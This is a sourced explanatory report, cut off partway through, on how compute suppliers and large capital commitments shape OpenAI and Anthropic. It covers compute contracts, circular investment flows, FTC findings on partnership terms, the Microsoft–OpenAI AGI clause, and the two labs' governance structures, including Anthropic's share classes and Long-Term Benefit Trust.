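# How compute suppliers and large capital commitments influence frontier AI labs

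## Who supplies computing power to AI labs, and how the money moves

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run those models. Some labs belong to a parent company that owns compute. Others rent, lease or buy it from compute suppliers, which include cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, chip makers such as Nvidia and data-centre operators such as CoreWeave. AIStockWire put the value of all signed compute contracts at $1.57 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 89% (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026).

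Many compute suppliers also own shares in the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers and develop rival models. The need to please a supplier and pay a large bill might lead a lab to build different products, release a model sooner or spend less on safety, or it might not change what the lab does. To find out which, one has to know what the labs buy, from whom, and with whose money.

### Training, serving and gigawatts

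Labs use computing power to train models and to serve them, which means running the finished models for users. The cost of serving rises with every question users ask. Anthropic gave the clearest view yet of the balance between training and serving in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including about $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. The site estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also says that customers want more than the pool can supply, so serving them leaves less chip time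 for research.

Companies usually state the size of a data centre in gigawatts (billions of watts) of electrical power. Chips differ too much between makers and generations for a chip count to be a useful measure, and the power a site can draw limits how many chips it can hold. Power is also scarce. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a *BloombergNEF* forecast that US data centres will fall 19 gigawatts short by 2035.

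Gigawatts convert only roughly into computing power. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. With the equipment around it, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts per chip but does 2.5 times the work, so a gigawatt of GB200s does the work of about 1.2 million H100s.

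Labs book this capacity long before they use it. Anthropic says it bought the compute it was using in mid-2026 12 to 18 months earlier. When demand exceeds its plans, it rents short-term compute, which it says typically costs more per unit. New sites take longer. OpenAI expects a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia to come online in 2028. Further up the supply chain, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* (2026), the memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and some customers of Coherent, which makes optical parts, are reserving volumes for 2028. A lab therefore has to choose its capacity before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will pay for it.

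### From chip maker to lab

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank of Italy, describes the supply chain step by step. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips. Broadcom designs some of its chips with large customers, and it produces Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU. Factories in Asia, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, manufacture the chips, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into racks. Cloud providers install the racks in data centres and rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the world cloud market. Finally, the labs use rented chip time to make models and sell access to them.

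In practice, deals often skip a step in the supply chain. Anthropic leases TPU equipment directly from Broadcom. CoreWeave, a specialist operator much smaller than the three big cloud providers, rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Buyers have few alternatives at several points in the supply chain. Carpinelli and colleagues call the main hardware segments oligopolies, protected from newcomers by high profit margins and very expensive factories. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract business ties from over 13,000 public documents, and found that compute and hardware was the most concentrated part of the network they measured. This part contains 740 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as if 18 companies held equal shares of them. Counts of reported ties only roughly approximate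 market share, and because the search began from 36 model developers, it covers the companies around them best. The researchers expect that weighting the ties by revenue would show more concentration.

### Labs that rent and labs whose parent owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit) mostly use what their parent companies own. Epoch AI estimated how much compute each lab had at its disposal at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

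| Lab | Estimate | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three is uncertain, and the estimates vary widely in quality. OpenAI disclosed its own capacity (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and 1.9 at the end of 2025), and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The main evidence for Anthropic is a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the Google and Meta figures rest on guesses about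 how each parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that all five labs together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. Both companies have grown since. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times its 2025 bill.

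A lab that rents computing power depends on a contract with another company, while an integrated lab depends on its parent's budget. The integrated lab can still lose computing power to competitors. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and some of that went to Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind. But a parent company can direct its own division without needing leverage over it, so supplier influence is mostly a question about OpenAI and Anthropic.

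The distinction between the two groups is becoming less clear. Meta has signed large deals to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX has rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic since May 2026, which makes it both a supplier and a rival. In the other direction, OpenAI is leading the design and financing of its Georgia site, and Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A lab that owned its data centre would no longer need to rent one, but it would still depend on a chip supplier.

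### One dollar round the loop

Much of the money in these arrangements returns to the company it came from. Amazon and Anthropic are a good example. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. One dollar of it might travel like this:

1. Amazon pays the dollar to Anthropic in return for a stake in the company.
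2. Anthropic spends the dollar on chip time in Amazon's data centres. Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue, out of which it has to pay for the chips and the electricity.
3. Anthropic uses the chip time to train and run Claude, its family of models, and Amazon offers Claude to its own cloud customers.
4. A customer pays Amazon a new dollar for Claude. Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which can spend it on chip time again.

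Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, or about 16 cents on the dollar. The rate may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue, roughly $7.8 billion, while its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, their share was about 35 cents on the dollar, but other partners received some of it, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount.

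Critics call such arrangements circular deals, because the same companies put cash into Anthropic and take it out again. How far the criticism holds depends on how much money comes from outside, through customers (step 4). In 2025 Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue and reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, so investors were paying part of the bill. Money still circulates between Anthropic and these companies, but in the first half of 2026 its revenue was nearly twice its compute costs. That revenue does not cover the far larger amounts of compute it has on order.

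Amazon also makes a non-cash profit when Anthropic's valuation rises, because its stake in the company is then worth more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a single quarter in which Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

Microsoft and OpenAI built an earlier version of the loop. Microsoft invested over $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, rented OpenAI its computing capacity and sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. They split the sales differently, however. Microsoft paid for the chips that ran the models on Azure and passed 20 percent of the revenue to OpenAI, until a renegotiation in April 2026 ended those payments. Chip makers have also made such deals. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips. Labs can also finance their suppliers. The German stock-market site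 Aktiencheck reported in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) that OpenAI has lent $1 billion to Cerebras, a small chip company that supplies it, and holds warrants on its shares.

The table below lists the main companies in each role in late 2026. It draws on the sources above, on Fortune (2026) for Anthropic's backers, and on UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* for Broadcom's part in Anthropic's financing.

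| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies compute | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Cerebras; chips from Nvidia and AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, AMD |
| Funds | Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Nvidia (reports differ on the amount) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia; AMD and Broadcom by agreement |
| Distributes its models | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
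| Competes | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI |

Microsoft fills all four roles for OpenAI, and three companies do for Anthropic. Anthropic describes the cloud providers in its prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

### Leverage, influence and three grades of evidence

Leverage is a supplier's ability to make a lab worse off if the lab does not do what the supplier wants. Influence is a change in a lab's decision that would not have happened without the supplier or the commitment. A supplier can have a lot of leverage but no influence, for instance because it never asks for anything the lab would refuse. Influence can also occur without anyone using leverage. For example, a lab with a large bill coming due may rush to release a paid product even though its supplier never asked it to.

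Anthropic's prospectus describes the leverage its cloud providers have over it. It says that moving workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", and that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much compute they allot to it and how hard they sell its models. Companies list risks in a prospectus because they could happen, so these disclosures are not evidence that Amazon or Google has ever withheld computing power from Anthropic.

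Claims about suppliers therefore need sorting by how much the evidence for them establishes. There are three grades:

- **Right or threat.** The supplier had a contractual right, or made a threat, that could hurt the lab.
- **Use.** The supplier exercised the right or carried out the threat.
- **Changed decision.** The lab decided differently as a result.

Suppose a contract lets a cloud company refuse new capacity to a lab that sells its models through a rival cloud. The clause alone is evidence that the company has this right, and a letter refusing the capacity would be evidence that it used it. To show that the letter changed the lab's decision, one would also need reason to think the lab had planned to sell through the rival and dropped the plan because of the letter. The lab's decision can also change before the supplier does anything, if the lab reads the clause and therefore never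 approaches the rival. Outsiders would see no sign of this.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to showing that a decision changed. OpenAI has no public filings of its own, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contract value. Suppliers' filings reveal little. Shares in seven suppliers fell on October 8, 2026, after a report about OpenAI's revenue. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) searched everything the seven filed that day and the next and found no mention of OpenAI by name. Nvidia's annual report mentions only "one AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI takes to be OpenAI. News coverage helps, but Cen and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the ties in their data appeared in only one document in a given month.

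Mixed motives are a harder problem, since they would remain even if every contract were public. Labs want revenue for themselves, and compute is scarce regardless of who sells it. Brockman has said that OpenAI must make "hard decisions on what models we actually train", and a shortage can force such choices without any supplier expressing a preference. Anthropic's sales through its suppliers' clouds grew from 11 percent of revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. This could mean that Anthropic is coming under its investors' control, but Anthropic says the clouds reach customers faster than it could alone. The sales figures fit both explanations, and only evidence of what Anthropic would otherwise have done, such as internal messages from the time, could decide between them.

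## What suppliers receive under their contracts

Labs and compute suppliers keep most of their contracts secret. The best public information about them comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator that can order companies to hand over documents for a study. In January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

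The companies' documents run only to September 2024, so they predate most of the compute the labs now have on order. Staff also removed names and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets. Findings typically refer to "at least one partnership", so readers often cannot tell which lab agreed to what. Staff did not assess whether the partnerships broke the law or harmed competition.

Two of the agency's commissioners supported publication but dissented from Section 5, where staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition, for example by making it harder for a lab to change clouds. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation, argued that a study of three partnerships finished within a year cannot support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".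 Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns, described the evidence as snapshots, and suggested a future study of whether contracts between clouds and labs contain design requirements that restrict speech. Neither commissioner pointed to an error in Section 4, where staff describe the contract terms. The report is therefore good evidence of suppliers' contractual rights but much weaker evidence of their effects.

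### Revenue and required spending

A revenue share gives the supplier a percentage of the lab's sales. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, all three partnerships had one, and it covered models that the lab sold directly to customers. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership. A supplier with a revenue share earns money even when a customer bypasses its cloud. It therefore has a reason to prefer a lab that sells more, although the revenue share gives it no say over the lab's products.

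A cloud spending commitment requires the lab to buy a set amount from the supplier. In a September 2023 contract, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, and it promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. The internal documents suggest that more than one company saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money. In return for their commitments, the labs got discounts, some much larger than those the clouds advertise. Staff could not say whether other big customers had negotiated equally good prices.

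### Hosting

A supplier with exclusive hosting rights is the only company that may run the lab's models, or some agreed part of them. Under a right of first refusal, which is weaker, the lab may look for capacity elsewhere but must first give the supplier the chance to provide it. Either right can stop a rival from winning the lab's business. With a right of first refusal, the supplier also learns how much new capacity the lab wants. FTC staff found that more than one partnership limited what the lab could do with other cloud providers.

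Even without such a clause, moving to another cloud is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Staff describe this in the section that the two commissioners rejected, but it is a documented event rather than a forecast.

### Technology, staff and information

A licence lets the supplier use the lab's technology in its own business. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data to do so.

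A company can make better use of a model it licenses if its engineers understand how the lab built it. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams, where they might spend most of their working time. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The exchange also gives the lab support from people who know the cloud provider's hardware.

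Suppliers also learn about the lab's business. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner's own API had (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) and received weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share this kind of information. One cloud company valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the infrastructure that AI would need, which would help it decide where to build data centres. Suppliers can also use a partnership to compete more directly with the lab. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

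In joint chip design, the lab tests a supplier's chips and advises on the next generation. Anthropic does this with Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, on its Trainium chips. A participant in one partnership estimated that such work had given the cloud company more performance for its money. At least one cloud company also wanted to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. The lab gets hardware that suits its models, but code written for one maker's chips often has to be rewritten for another's. In January 2025 Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that relied on those chips could not change clouds without also changing chips. Anthropic has since ordered Google's TPU chips directly from Broadcom, which makes it easier to leave Google's cloud without changing chips.

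Consultation rights, which are separate from votes and board seats, are the least specific of the rights suppliers receive. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to advise the lab, and at least one entitled the supplier to advance notice of important decisions. Notice alone gives a supplier time to object but no veto. Staff found that companies had used these rights to differing degrees, but did not publish an example of a lab changing a decision after a consultation.

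### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement from 2019 to 2026

Outsiders can follow Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI through all its main versions. The companies have announced most of the important changes, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against both made the 2019 contract and many internal documents public. Much of the agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people. The table lists the main terms.

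| Version | Who could host OpenAI's models | What Microsoft could use | What OpenAI paid | What reaching AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft | Technology from before AGI, under a commercial licence | Cloud bills, and profits up to a cap | Microsoft's commercial rights would not have covered AGI |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Technology from before AGI, under an exclusive licence | Cloud bills, a revenue share, and profits up to a higher cap | As before, but with a reported profit test for AGI |
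| October 2025 | Microsoft for API products; any cloud for some others | Models and products until 2032; research methods until 2030 at the latest | $250 billion in new cloud purchases, and a revenue share | The end of Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods |
| February 2026 | Microsoft for "stateless" APIs and OpenAI's own products | No change | No change; the revenue share includes sales through other clouds | No change |
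| April 2026 | Any cloud, but Microsoft first | Models and products until 2032, without exclusivity | A revenue share until 2030, up to a total cap | Nothing in the announced terms |

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence, according to court exhibits reported by the news site GeekWire. In 2020 it added an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer at least as much as it wanted the technology. In a June 2019 memo to the board, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI. Scott wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer so demanding that serving it would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build, GeekWire reported. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from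 cloud sales than from its investment.

Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI came with a $10 billion investment, and Azure was to run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Part of the investment was access to Microsoft's servers, according to Semafor's *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*. OpenAI's structure capped investors' returns, but the caps were high. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned dossier that cites a court order, divides this into $20 billion on the 2019 investment, $12 billion on the 2021 one and $60 billion on the 2023 one. The dossier is a weak source, but its figures add up to the amount disclosed in court.

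At some point after 2023, Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing supply was reduced to a right of first refusal, which the October 2025 agreement ended. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would in return buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also gained the right to serve US national security customers through any cloud. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. The timing suggests that the right of first refusal had mattered, but OpenAI needed more capacity in any case, and the timing does not show that Microsoft had ever used the right to block a deal.

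When Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that their agreement had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said Azure was still the exclusive host for stateless APIs, which keep no memory between requests, including any that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. The October announcement had reserved "API products" for Azure without using the word "stateless". The narrower wording seems to allow Amazon to host services that do keep a memory between requests, such as agents working through a long task. Microsoft would earn money from those too, because its revenue share covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

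Two months later the companies dropped the exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products through any cloud. GeekWire reported that less than 24 hours after the change, Amazon launched a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for offering AI models to cloud customers. This is the best evidence in the agreement's history that a contractual right changed what a lab did, because OpenAI and Amazon were evidently ready to sell the models through Bedrock before the restriction ended.

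Under the new terms, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total that The Information, a technology news site, put at $38 billion. The announcement included no change to the $250 billion cloud purchase. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue by March 2025. The Information, which also counted server rental and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, put revenue at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on the partnership, including data centres, at more than $100 billion.

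### Why both companies had a stake in the meaning of AGI

OpenAI deliberately excluded AGI from its first licence to Microsoft. In 2019 it said it needed a lot of money for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The exclusion let OpenAI license its existing models without also licensing the technology that its charter promised would benefit all of humanity. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the exclusion through the companies' later announcements.

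It also made a great deal of money depend on a technical judgement. The 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). People can reasonably disagree about which work counts and how well a system has to do it. OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If the board declared that it had, Microsoft would lose access to future models, and OpenAI could sell them without Microsoft. So OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, whatever the systems could do.

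The 2023 agreement reportedly made the test for AGI financial. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's $92 billion target was close to that sum. In effect, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its systems were able to earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. This protected Microsoft from an opportunistic declaration of AGI, but it also made the contract's definition differ more from the ordinary meaning. A system that outperformed people at most work could have failed the test if competition kept its price low. The two companies could also disagree over how much a system was able to earn.

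In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI. If the panel had confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's research methods, which the agreement treats separately from finished models. Microsoft could have kept using the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but would no longer have seen how OpenAI was developing new models. The panel reduced the risk of a self-serving decision, but both companies still had an interest in the result, and Microsoft did not name the panel's members when it announced the agreement.

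The April 2026 amendment replaced the judgement about AGI with fixed dates and a cap. The revenue share now runs through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it. Under these terms, neither company now gains or loses money when someone decides that a model is AGI. OpenAI also gave up the exit it had reserved in 2019, so if it built AGI in 2027, Microsoft would still have a licence to its models for another five years. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody found out how its board or the panel would have decided.

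### What Microsoft could not do

The agreement also restricted Microsoft. In October 2025 the company announced that it could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that earlier terms had prevented this. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, limits would apply to the computing power used for those models. Microsoft described the limits as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the day, so they would not have constrained it immediately. The April 2026 announcement does not mention the limits, so it is unclear whether they still applied after the AGI clause ended.

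Soon after the October agreement, Microsoft formed a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence". The contract may have delayed such a project, but cost had also discouraged it. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In an April 2022 email, Nadella worried that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft, as Microsoft had outgrown IBM after supplying software for IBM's personal computers. At one of the cloud companies in the FTC study, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both a partner's models and their own. A supplier with a licence to a leading lab's models has less reason to build its own, even if its contract allows it to.

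### Terms that affect the release of a model

Some of these rights limit when and how a lab can release a model. FTC staff found that at least one partnership required the models on the partner's cloud to match those on the lab's own API. The lab could not release a new model by itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own customers. One cloud company called simultaneous availability its "core ask" and also sought equal features, prices and marketing.

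Under a parity term, a lab's release date can depend on the slower of two engineering teams. If the lab's API is ready on Monday and the partner's cloud needs another two weeks, the lab has to wait. Depending on how the contract defines a release, a lab that wanted to release a model gradually, starting with a few of its own API customers, might also have to include the partner's cloud from the start. Staff did not name the lab or report an actual delay. They found a case in which a lab intended to put cloud platforms ahead of its own services, but a lab might choose that order simply to reach more customers.

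The October 2025 agreement also lets OpenAI publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet "requisite capability criteria". Microsoft has a commercial interest in such a condition, because customers can run an open-weight model on any cloud without paying for Azure. The companies have not published the criteria, so it is unclear whether their purpose is to keep the strongest models closed. Microsoft's research rights under the agreement also covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The announced terms do not settle whether Microsoft could have sold a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back. The terms require "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models made after AGI but do not define them.

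Since April 2026 OpenAI's products have had to ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this means OpenAI would have to wait if Azure could not yet run a new product but Microsoft chose to add what was missing. OpenAI did not say how long that wait could last or how far ahead of other clouds "first" has to be. A lead of several months would restore much of the exclusivity that the amendment ended. Amazon's quick preview on Bedrock does not show how long the lead must be, because Azure already offered OpenAI's models.

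## Votes, board seats and regulators' findings on control

Shareholders normally control a company by electing its directors, who choose the chief executive. The labs' largest suppliers own large stakes but cannot elect directors. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025. Both labs designed their voting rules so that investors would not have final control. A supplier might still influence a lab without votes, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined that possibility in three published decisions.

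### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share. The prospectus it had filed in October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
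| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon holds 14.7 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7 percent, all of it in Class N, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at over $300 billion. Amazon invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and would hold 23.8 percent if it converted them all. It holds less because it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del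 capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the caps as 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. Amazon's 14.7 percent is already above 12, so either its cap applies to a narrower measure or one of the figures is wrong.

Class N shares do have a vote in a few cases. Delaware law generally lets a class of shares vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. Amazon and Google hold 65.5 percent of Class N, so together they could probably block such a change. They could not use this vote to hurry or stop the release of a model. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

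The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. If the founders agreed, they could outvote an investor who held every Class A share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides. Without a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders, so a split among the founders could let public investors decide. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide ordinary votes, but Amazon and Google still could not take part. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow down any investor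 trying to replace the board.

The Trust, not the founders' share, elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, even when a company's actions could harm people who own no stock. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust elected one of five directors, and the number was to rise to three.

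The Trust has no direct power over models. It does not set strategy and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, cannot dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and wait for the new directors to act. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members when the company filed its prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

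Critics doubted the Trust's independence well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to settle the matter. After reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in the newsletter thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' Class E votes are for special matters like this and depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google have no part in that decision. However, founders and employees who own shares gain when Anthropic grows, as Amazon and Google do, so they might oppose a costly delay without any supplier asking them to.

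### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement left the right out. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

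In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27 percent. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has since raised more money, including from Amazon, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now. The Foundation has a special right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and remove them at any time, which matters more than the size of its stake. Microsoft did not receive this right, although its stake was slightly larger.

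The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to oppose it, on conditions they published that month. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

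This committee has much more direct control over releases than Anthropic's Trust, because it can stop a release without replacing anyone. Its independence is less certain, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the conditions took effect. The attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board.

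The conditions stop Microsoft from using its position as a shareholder to argue that a safety measure would cost it too much, but they do not reduce what OpenAI owes Microsoft for computing power. If the committee halts a product, OpenAI loses that product's revenue and still has to pay for the data centres.

### How the CMA defines control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, which lets a company materially affect another's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, which lets it determine that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which gives it outright voting control. "Policy" means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

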